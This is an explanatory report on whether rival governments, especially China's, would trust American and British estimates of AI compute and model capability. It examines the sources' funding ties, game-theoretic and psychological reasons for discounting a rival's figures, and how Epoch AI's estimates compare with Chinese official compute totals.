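# Would rival governments trust American and British estimates of AI compute and capability?

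## What it takes for a government to believe a rival's figures

Governments that plan for artificial intelligence, or negotiate over it, want to know how much computing power ("compute") each country has to train and run AI systems, and how capable its models are. Most public figures on both come from a few American and British organisations. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from an American research group, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Officials in Beijing, Moscow or New Delhi know that this estimate comes from a country with a stake in the answer.

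The evidence consists of compute estimates and capability evaluations. To estimate compute, researchers estimate the number of chips from customs records, production data and other traces. They often express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. No treaty requires a state to declare its compute or its AI capabilities, so outsiders estimate them.

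### The main producers and their ties

Epoch AI, the best-known source of compute estimates, is a nonprofit registered in the United States. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's grants, listed in Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, total about $47.8 million since June 2022, and nearly half of that arrived in October 2026. Epoch has also worked for the British government's technology department, the European Union's AI Office, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and every client on its public list is American, British or an EU body. It does not lobby, and it seeks full editorial control over what it publishes. It also holds semiconductor and AI shares. Epoch admits in *What is Epoch* that it made a mistake in how it disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark.

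METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures what AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) can do. It relies on donations and accepts free access to models from AI companies, but no money. Its funders include the British government's AI Security Institute, and it has a contract with the EU's AI Office.

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* describes the index as independent and says demand for neutral measurement is growing. The index's steering committee includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google. The institute relies on philanthropy, and an outside summary of the report, *AI Index*, lists Google, OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation among the 2026 funders.

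The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing body for AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026), but most of its published tests carry the older name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center's mission includes assessing "adversary" systems, representing American interests abroad and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. It also leads a task force whose members, NIST says, include the Defense Department and the National Security Agency.

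CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The same story describes the centre as having stopped publishing its research, but any halt was partial or temporary, since NIST's publications list includes an entry on a Chinese model released in mid-August 2026 and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027.

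Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and spends £66 million a year. It describes its task as informing the British and allied governments, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. When Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, gave the institute its present name, he promised tests of models from any country and said Britain would share the research "with our allies" (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

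The producers disclose most of these ties on their own websites, and the ties do not make any figure wrong. But they make the five producers less independent of one another than they appear in a list. Epoch supplies data to the AI Index, has built a benchmark with METR and advises the department that houses UK AISI. UK AISI funds METR and has run joint tests with CAISI. If a foreign ministry finds the same number in two of these places, both may come from a single estimate.

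### Believing, quoting and agreeing

A government can believe a foreign figure privately, quote it publicly, or accept it as the basis of an agreement. Each carries its own risks, and a figure good enough for one may be useless for another.

A government takes the least risk when it believes a rival's figures privately. A planning ministry in Beijing can use an American estimate in its own forecasts, adjust it for suspected bias, and compare it with what Chinese companies report, all without telling anyone. If the estimate proves wrong, the ministry can drop it. A government with few sources of its own has more reason to rely on a foreign estimate but is less able to correct it.

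Whether a government quotes a figure in public is weak evidence of whether its officials believe it, because they choose what to quote with an audience in mind. They may cite a ranking that their own analysts doubt because it flatters the country, or leave out an estimate that they use privately because it embarrasses them.

If two governments agreed to cap the compute each may hold, estimates of that compute would create obligations. The governments would need to settle who may revise the count, from what data, and what happens when one side objects. They would also need more precise estimates than planners do. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. A planner can work with a range that wide, but under a cap, whether China had complied could depend on which end of the range was used.

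### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash and colleagues (2003) offered a test for such evidence in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*. They argued that scientific information is more likely to affect decisions when its users find it salient, credible and legitimate all at once. The article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later work on eruption warnings.

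*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a companion paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), defines information as salient when it bears on a choice that the user actually faces. Information is credible when the user thinks it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate when the user thinks the process that produced it was unbiased and fair, and took the user's own interests and circumstances into account. All three are judgments by particular audiences, so the same forecast can satisfy a legislature in one country and fail with farmers in another. Information must also meet a threshold for each quality, and exceeding one threshold does not make up for missing another.

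An estimate can be credible without being legitimate, because users judge the two qualities on different grounds. They judge credibility by the method or, when that is too technical, by what Cash and colleagues call proxies, such as the producer's record of being right. Legitimacy depends on who took part and who chose the questions. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, the founders gave priority to peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries nonetheless began to object that the process lacked scientists and perspectives from their part of the world, an objection that would have applied even if every number had been correct.

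A compute estimate can fail in the same way. An analyst in Beijing might redo Epoch's calculations from the same customs records, find no error, and still point out that no Chinese institution helped decide what counts as AI compute, how to compare a Huawei chip with an American one, or whether an Nvidia product should be the unit of measurement. With CAISI, the problem starts earlier because its mission already classes some of the systems it tests as belonging to an adversary.

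Cash and colleagues found that separating scientists from politics raises credibility but lowers legitimacy by leaving people out, while bringing more parties in can make the science look politically tainted. Their cases, however, concern water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where most users wanted help with a practical problem. A lack of legitimacy need not stop a rival government from privately believing an estimate, because intelligence services routinely use information produced without regard for their interests. A lack of legitimacy is a far greater obstacle to an agreement, which each government must defend at home as fair.

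### Messages that nobody can check

Game theory gives a reason to discount a rival's word, apart from any question of fairness. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender issues a message, the receiver acts on it, and the action affects both. Sending the message does not itself affect either side's payoff, and the receiver cannot verify it, which economists call cheap talk. If the two want different things, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its conduct alone. An unverifiable message can convey less as the parties' interests diverge.

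A standard example shows how quickly a source's bias reduces the information it can convey. In the example, a country's compute lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The ministry wants to act on the true value, the source wants it to act as though the value were 0.1 higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. Exact reports would not last, because the ministry would learn to subtract 0.1, the source would add more to compensate, and so on. The source can convey at most one of two messages, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the ministry then acts as if the value were 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is 0.3 because at that value the source wants the ministry to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the source wants a shift of 0.25 or more, its messages carry no information.

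In this model, an honest source loses along with a dishonest one, because a receiver who cannot tell them apart has to treat them alike. Being able to check their claims solves this problem. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, begun by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, in which a sender may withhold information but cannot lie. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the formal condition, which is that each type of sender has a signal that only that type can send. For example, a country with half a million chips cannot show a million.

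When governments can prove what they have, observers can learn even from silence. If every country wants to look strong, the strongest will prove its strength. Observers then assume that the countries that stay silent are weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to come forward, and so on until only the weakest has nothing to gain by disclosing. This reasoning works only if a government consistently wants to look strong, or consistently wants to look weak, and observers know which. Governments often don't meet this condition, which makes their silence hard to interpret. The same government may want to look strong to investors and weak to the foreign officials who decide on export controls, and it may have military reasons to conceal the location of a data centre.

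Evidence about AI falls between the two models. Epoch's database of chip imports is open, and a foreign statistician can trace much of it to customs records that Epoch did not create. Anyone with enough hardware can also rerun a published test on a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are available for download. Outsiders cannot rerun a test whose questions are secret. The data company Scale AI built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI and kept the questions private, because developers' models can learn a public test and score well without the underlying ability. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that holding the data back lets testers trust the results. But to a Chinese official who cannot see the questions, the score is much like cheap talk unless somebody both sides accept has inspected the test.

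### How a biased source can be useful

A source with a known slant can still be useful to a ministry. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that a rational decision maker with only imperfect advice can do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. When an adviser who nearly always favours a project warns against it, the warning carries weight because it goes against the adviser's bias. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where leaders answer for their mistakes and especially need early warning.

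Numbers make the asymmetry visible. A ministry gives even odds that China's share of world compute is low or high. A foreign source leans towards saying "low": it reports "low" with probability 0.9 when that is true, and with probability 0.6 when it is false. The ministry should expect to hear "low" three times in four. By Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence ought to shift a belief, the chance that the share really is low after such a report is

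0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The ministry has learned little. A report of "high" comes with probability 0.4 if the share is high and 0.1 if it is low, so belief in "high" rises to

0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8.

The biased source is right 65% of the time overall. A neutral source that is right 65% of the time in either case would leave the ministry 65% confident in whatever it reported. Which source is more useful depends on the decision. If the ministry must be at least 70% sure that China's share is high before it changes its policy, only the biased source can persuade it. If it needs 62% confidence that the share is low, only the neutral source can. Calvert used this kind of reasoning to show that it can be rational to seek out advisers who lean towards a favoured option, a habit that psychologists had treated as a failing.

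Reports against interest, meaning findings that hurt the author's own side, are therefore the most persuasive part of a rival's output. A statement in the American AI Index that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" should persuade a sceptical Chinese reader more than a statement that the American lead is secure. But this inference depends on knowing what the source wants, which is often unclear for AI figures. An American group might understate China's compute to show that export controls work, or overstate it to win support for spending at home. Suppose the ministry thinks the source is equally likely to lean towards "low", as in the example, or towards "high" to the same degree. Averaged over the two possibilities, the source reports correctly 65% of the time whether the true answer is low or high. The ministry's belief in whichever answer is reported therefore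 moves to 0.65, and a surprising answer is no more persuasive than an expected one.

Repeated reports strengthen belief only if their sources are independent. If two independent sources with the bias in the example both reported "low", belief in "low" would rise from 0.6 to about 0.69, and if both reported "high", belief in "high" would rise to 0.94. If one source reprints the other, the second report adds nothing, which is the risk when the AI Index and Epoch agree on a number that Epoch supplied.

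Ministries can also consult domestic advisers. Park and Squintani (2024) analysed a leader who can consult either an expert with similar views but imprecise information or a more biased expert with more precise or more independent information, and found a trade-off between them. A Chinese planner faces a similar choice between a loyal institute that repeats official totals and a foreign group that counts chips, but can consult both when forming a private view.

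### Judging a proposal by its author

In the models so far, people discount a rival's statement by the right amount. Experiments on negotiation suggest that they may discount it too much. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, psychologists at Stanford, used the term reactive devaluation for the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Ross (1995) later devoted a chapter to it, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*. In the best-known test, Stillinger, Ross and their co-workers stopped pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area during the last years of the Cold War and described a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, varying only who had supposedly proposed it. Of those who believed that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The share was 80% when the plan was attributed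 to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when it was attributed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. A related study at Stanford found that students rated a concession over the university's investments in South Africa lower once they heard that the university was about to make it.

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) studied the question in a live conflict. They first showed Israeli Jews an actual Israeli-written peace plan, which participants rated lower when they believed it came from the Palestinians rather than their own government. In the second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when the experimenters attributed it to the other side. Jewish participants' judgments also differed by political leaning. Jewish "hawks", like Arab participants, judged a proposal from the dovish Israeli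 government of the day to be relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish "doves" did not. A third study examined whether people interpret the same terms differently when they think they know who wrote them.

Some of this discounting is reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a later study of Israeli opinion, points out that someone unsure what a proposal is worth can sensibly treat an opponent's support for it as information. This is close to Crawford and Sobel's logic. Yet participants in these experiments could read the terms, and their judgments still changed when the proposal was attributed to someone else. For the same reason, publishing data and methods may persuade fewer readers than the theory of verifiable disclosure predicts.

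The experiments apply only partly to AI figures, because they tested how students, passers-by and other members of the public judged proposals, not how ministries judged data. The merit of a peace plan depends partly on the intentions of whoever offers it, but a count of chips is right or wrong whoever made it. Ministries also employ specialists who can examine a method for weeks, and they suffer the consequences of their errors, so a source's name probably affects their private beliefs less than it affects a pedestrian's first reaction. The name matters more when a ministry quotes a figure or agrees to it, because the ministry must then persuade the kind of people the psychologists sampled. In the American survey, support for the plan was 46 percentage points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev rather than Reagan, and attributing it to unnamed analysts recovered 36 of those points.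 If even part of that effect holds for measurements, the name on a joint count of compute would affect its chances of ratification, whatever the count contained.

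## How much AI compute does China have? American estimates and Chinese official figures

Epoch AI published three estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute within about eighteen months, putting it at 15%, just over 5% and about 10%. The estimates differ mainly because Epoch measured different things: where a sample of large computing clusters was located, who owned the chips that manufacturers had sold, and which countries the chips reached. Chinese government bodies publish their own national totals in a different unit. Their total for the end of 2025 converts to roughly 9% of the world's AI compute, although changing one assumption in the conversion could halve that figure.

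### A survey of individual clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reached the 15% figure by listing machines one at a time. Researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote the paper. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus with chips suited to training AI models and at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful system at the time. By March 2025, that threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents.

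The researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, with separate searches for each country. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. They then removed duplicates and checked the remaining 2,500 or so possible systems by hand. Further entries came from the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners join voluntarily, from Epoch's records of notable AI models and from existing lists of Chinese systems. Two Chinese-language analysts ran their own searches for China and Hong Kong. The database grew to 825 entries, and the researchers analysed 470 of them after excluding systems that were too small, doubtful, still only planned, possibly duplicated or possibly spread over several sites.

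Where an owner had not reported a cluster's performance, they multiplied the number of chips by the manufacturer's advertised maximum speed. They estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total in March 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, and China about 15%. A United Nations panel later repeated these shares. The shares are based on where the machines are located, so a Chinese company's cluster in Malaysia would count for Malaysia, and a Chinese customer who rents time on an American cluster adds nothing to China's share.

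The paper estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Measured against public estimates of chip production, the dataset includes 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s, under 4% of Google's own chips and under 1.5% of the A800s and H800s that Nvidia made for China. It includes 43% of Meta's reported chips, 3% of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's or Apple's. China's share in the data rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 and then fell. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the rise was real.

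A small sample can still give the right shares if it covers the same fraction of every country's capacity. But if it covered 20% of Chinese capacity and 10% of American capacity, the true American lead would be ten to one instead of five to one. If those rates were reversed, the lead would be two and a half to one.

Pilz and colleagues checked the Chinese part of their list against an estimate of China's total capacity by IDC, an American market research firm. The list covered between 10 and 20% of IDC's total in each year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as its estimated coverage worldwide. They found no reliable national total for checking any other country in the same way. The journalist Gu reported that IDC had published its estimate jointly with Inspur, a Chinese server maker, so the main outside check on the Chinese share comes partly from a Chinese company.

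American officials have been cautious with these data too. Federal Reserve staff (2026) reworked Epoch's figures and treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

### Chinese entries without names

Epoch AI published the names, sources and specifications of clusters outside China and Hong Kong. It removed the names and links from the Chinese entries and rounded their values to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 H100-equivalents appears as 10,000 and one of 16,000 as 20,000. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, though researchers can ask for it. They explained that Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost content or started serving malware, and that they wanted to protect their sources.

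Chinese operators have reasons to keep their supercomputers secret. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of new Chinese systems often led to American sanctions. The United States put the manufacturers Sugon and Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, and that October the United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips. Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions probably caused the secrecy and the export controls may have increased it.

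A sceptic can therefore trace the American total cluster by cluster but must take the Chinese total largely on trust. Officials in Beijing might recognise some of their own clusters in the rounded entries, but a statistician in India or Brazil has no way to identify them.

Epoch has since retired that dataset and now sends users to a database of named data centres. In November 2026 it added *Huawei Horinger*, a page that tracks construction at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Analysts checked satellite images for finished cooling towers and the coloured blur of spinning fan blades, and concluded that three buildings were operating by August 2026. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment and assumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips filled the racks to about 76%, the occupancy reported for the district. They arrived at 170 megawatts and 81,000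 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

The date for a fourth building comes from a local government notice of its completion, plus three months to install servers. Anyone who buys the same satellite images can dispute the dates, and deleting a Chinese web page would not remove the evidence. The chip types and the occupancy are assumptions, and satellite images cannot show how heavily the chips are used.

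### Counting chips from sales, ownership and customs

In January 2026, Epoch AI began estimating compute from the number of AI chips sold, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and news coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Its first world total exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

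Three months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigned those chips to owners. It estimated that Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total near 20 million.

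The 5% figure covers only Chinese-owned Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that were delivered legally. It excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's separate study, *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates the smuggled chips in two ways. From the export side, it scales up alleged diversions found in indictments and press investigations to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. From the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by a typical volume, which gives about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total.

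In the same study, Epoch equates 300,000 H100-equivalents with a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips bring the total to about 1.9 million, or around 9% of the world's compute. Including them closes most of the gap between the 5% figure and the 10% that Epoch AI derived from customs and production records in October 2026. The 10% figure counts chips by where they ended up.

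*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates a higher total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies rent or run them. The remaining 1.8 million consist of 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. The manufacturers' figure includes about 200,000 from smaller firms that Epoch's ownership count leaves out. Because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch, the closeness of the two totals is weak confirmation.

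### What Chinese officials count

Chinese officials call AI compute "intelligent computing power", and two government bodies publish totals for it. A vice-minister of Industry and Information Technology said the total had reached 788 EFLOPS by the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The figure comes from the ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT's report on AI computing centres, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), labels it FP16, meaning 16-bit arithmetic. Five days after the vice-minister spoke, the head of the National Data Administration gave a nearly identical total of 780,000 PFLOPS (780 EFLOPS), according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

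The National Data Administration reported that China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI compute in FP16 at the end of 2025. Gao (2026) writes in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* that this placed China second in the world, but does not give the source of the figures for other countries.

By the middle of 2026 the two official series had diverged, and their totals for June differed by about 10%. The industry ministry reported 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of the month, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026), and Xinhua (2026) put twelve-month growth at 177%. For the same date, the director of the National Institute of Data Development announced 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), up 50.9% since the end of 2025, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The growth rates show that the two figures continue separate series, since 2,185 EFLOPS is 177% above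 the ministry's earlier 788 EFLOPS, and 2.4 million PFLOPS is 50.9% above the data administration's earlier 1.59 million.

The jump in late 2025 is harder to explain. Official capacity doubled in six months, adding about 800 EFLOPS, equivalent to 810,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. IDC and Inspur had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for the whole of 2025, a third less than the official year-end total. Epoch's median estimate for chips smuggled during 2025 is only 480,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's H20, the main chip it could still legally sell to China, had been subject to American licensing since April. Chinese-made chips and older purchases that were installed late could account for part of the increase. Some of it may also reflect wider reporting, since the National Data Administration started a national system for monitoring computing power that year.

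At the end of December 2025, that system could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS and dispatch 96,000 to users, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). The monitored capacity is a little over half of the 1.59 million PFLOPS that the same agency declared for that month, so the rest must have been reported some other way.

### Number formats, scope and double counting

A chip performs fewer operations per second when each number has more digits. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Readers therefore need to know the format to interpret an official total, and Chinese planners have changed formats. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) notes that an earlier programme aimed for national capacity of 300 EFLOPS in 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. Comparing that target directly with the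 16-bit result of 1,590 EFLOPS would wrongly suggest that China had exceeded its plan fivefold.

CAICT's report contains a similar mismatch. It puts the capacity of the eight national computing hubs at 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, 80.8% of it intelligent computing power. That is about 174 EFLOPS, or 22% of the national total a few months later. Yet the head of the National Data Administration said in December that the hubs held 80% of the country's intelligent computing power. CAICT does not say which number format the hub figure uses, and a 32-bit count might explain much of the gap.

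The figures also differ in what they count. The total that CAICT quotes for Shenzhen includes centres still under construction. Cities also run trading platforms that list capacity elsewhere. Shanghai's offers machines in Xinjiang and Hunan, and Wuxi's includes 524 PFLOPS from outside the city. According to an article published by the National Bureau of Statistics, Qingdao has a total capacity of about 8,283 PFLOPS, but its platform can dispatch more than 33,000. Adding up the capacity on such platforms would count some machines twice. It is unclear whether any of this double counting affects the national totals.

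### Converting the official total

In dense 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 supplies about 0.989 PFLOPS. The official total for the end of 2025 converts as follows:

1,590,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 1.61 million H100-equivalents

Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, of which this is about 9.4%. Against the world total of about 20 million implied by Epoch's ownership data, it is 8%. The same conversion gives these results for the other official figures, on the assumption that all of them use 16-bit arithmetic:

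| Date of count | Official body | Published total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 EFLOPS | 0.80 million |
| Announced August 2025 | National Data Administration | 780,000 PFLOPS | 0.79 million |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1.59 million PFLOPS | 1.61 million |
| End of June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.21 million |
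| End of June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2.4 million PFLOPS | 2.43 million |

The assumption that matters most is how many of China's chips support 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, and uses a chip's 16-bit speed only if the chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A chip that also doubles its speed counts the same under either method, but a chip without 8-bit support counts for half as much under Epoch's. If none of China's chips supported it, the official total would shrink to about 800,000 H100-equivalents, under 5% of the world's compute. The Nvidia chips sold to China in recent years support 8-bit arithmetic, so the true figure is probably nearer the top of the range.

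The choice of number format affected the size of the American lead in the 2025 survey. Pilz and colleagues put American clusters at 910 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and Chinese clusters at 190, a ratio of nearly five to one. For the same machines, their totals in H100-equivalents were 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one, because that measure uses each chip's lowest-precision available format.

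Chip ratings also add uncertainty. Nvidia advertises a "sparse" speed, which is twice the dense speed and assumes that the chip can skip many of the calculations. If some Chinese operators reported sparse speeds, the official total is too high. Ratings are also a poor measure of useful work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that unstable and poorly documented software holds Chinese chips back, while ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia's H20 has a low rated speed but enough memory bandwidth to run finished models very well.

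The dates do not match exactly either. Epoch counts a chip when its maker books the sale, often weeks or months before anyone switches it on. It also counts cumulative sales, while an official survey of working centres may leave out chips that have broken or not yet been installed.

Installed capacity also differs from capacity in use. The industry ministry reports that 71.4% of the racks in the country's computing centres were in use in mid-2026, but an occupied rack may hold idle chips. CAICT acknowledges that use varies widely between centres, and it is most critical of those built by local governments and state companies. It adds that even a well-run cluster typically trains models at no more than 40 to 50% of its theoretical speed.

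Despite these uncertainties, the official total of 1.6 million is close to Epoch's 1.9 million and ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. This agreement is more informative than a match between two American sources would be, because the Chinese and American figures appear to rest on different evidence. ChinaTalk did not use the official total, which a reader pointed out in the comments. The National Data Administration, which advertises China's world rank, has little reason to understate the total. The figures therefore make it unlikely that Epoch has missed most of China's AI compute, or that Chinese officials have overstated it several-fold.

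China's official figures cannot confirm an estimate of its share of AI compute to within a few percentage points, because errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. They also cannot show how much smuggling there is, because the official total is not broken down by type or origin of chip.

### Compute estimates in the export-control debate

People in Washington use estimates of Chinese compute mainly as evidence about export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Huawei's and Nvidia's output to argue for keeping the controls. It contends that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's. It also contends that if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.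 An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the sale would also nearly triple the official Chinese total for 2025.

Epoch AI's own estimates can be used to make the same argument. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

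High estimates of Chinese compute also lead to calls for controls. ChinaTalk's total is large because it includes the foreign data centres that Chinese companies use, and the article concludes that the United States needs "mechanisms that enable us to monitor our adversary", including rules that would make cloud companies identify their customers. Low estimates suggest that the controls work and should stay, while high ones suggest that they have gaps and need tightening, so Beijing would gain little in Washington by correcting an error in either direction. It would do better to keep chip types and locations secret, and the official totals omit both.

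Chinese companies that want state support for domestic chips and those that want permission to buy Nvidia's also have reason to describe the same stock of chips differently. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that by January 2026 other Chinese technology leaders were speaking openly of a compute gap with the United States.

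### Can anyone recompute the result?

Defenders of the American estimates can answer that readers don't need to trust Epoch's motives, because Epoch publishes its data under an open licence and shares much of its code. Federal Reserve staff and ChinaTalk have both built on the data and added their own judgments. A Chinese institute could do the same by replacing Epoch's rating for an Ascend chip with its own measurement and publishing the new figure for China's share of compute.

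The result of Epoch's smuggling study depends heavily on the proportion of smuggling that investigators detect. The study's main text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80% for this proportion, while a footnote gives 10 to 60%. A critic can find this discrepancy, choose another rate and run the model again. This choice matters because the same confirmed cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%.

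But open code does not make the inputs neutral. About a third of Epoch's total for China comes from a model that relies on American indictments and Western press reports, and Epoch notes that courts have not ruled on most of the allegations. Its ownership estimates also draw on commercial research that is only partly public, and the details of the Chinese clusters in the 2025 survey remain private. A Chinese institute could fill some of these gaps from domestic records, but only by releasing the kind of information that has led to sanctions.

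Chinese official researchers use American figures. CAICT's 2025 report names IDC as its source for the size of China's AI computing market and for shipments of domestic chips. The report also says, without giving a source, that the computing power needed to train leading models grows 4.1-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues give the same rate for notable AI models, citing Epoch's research.

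## How far behind are Chinese models? Two American answers and their reception in China

In spring 2026, two American institutions compared the best Chinese and American models and published answers that sound incompatible. On 13 April, Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the AI Index, put the American lead at 2.7%. On 1 May, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. Chinese state media publicised Stanford's findings, while Chinese officials appear to have said nothing publicly about CAISI's. The contrast is a rough test of whether Chinese audiences judge an American measurement by its source or its result.

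### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published five reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. The first compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model did better on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software-engineering and hacking tasks. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and said the results showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to run such tests. The centre's duties also include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.

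In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. However, it scored 93% on a high-school mathematics test, the best result of the seven models compared.

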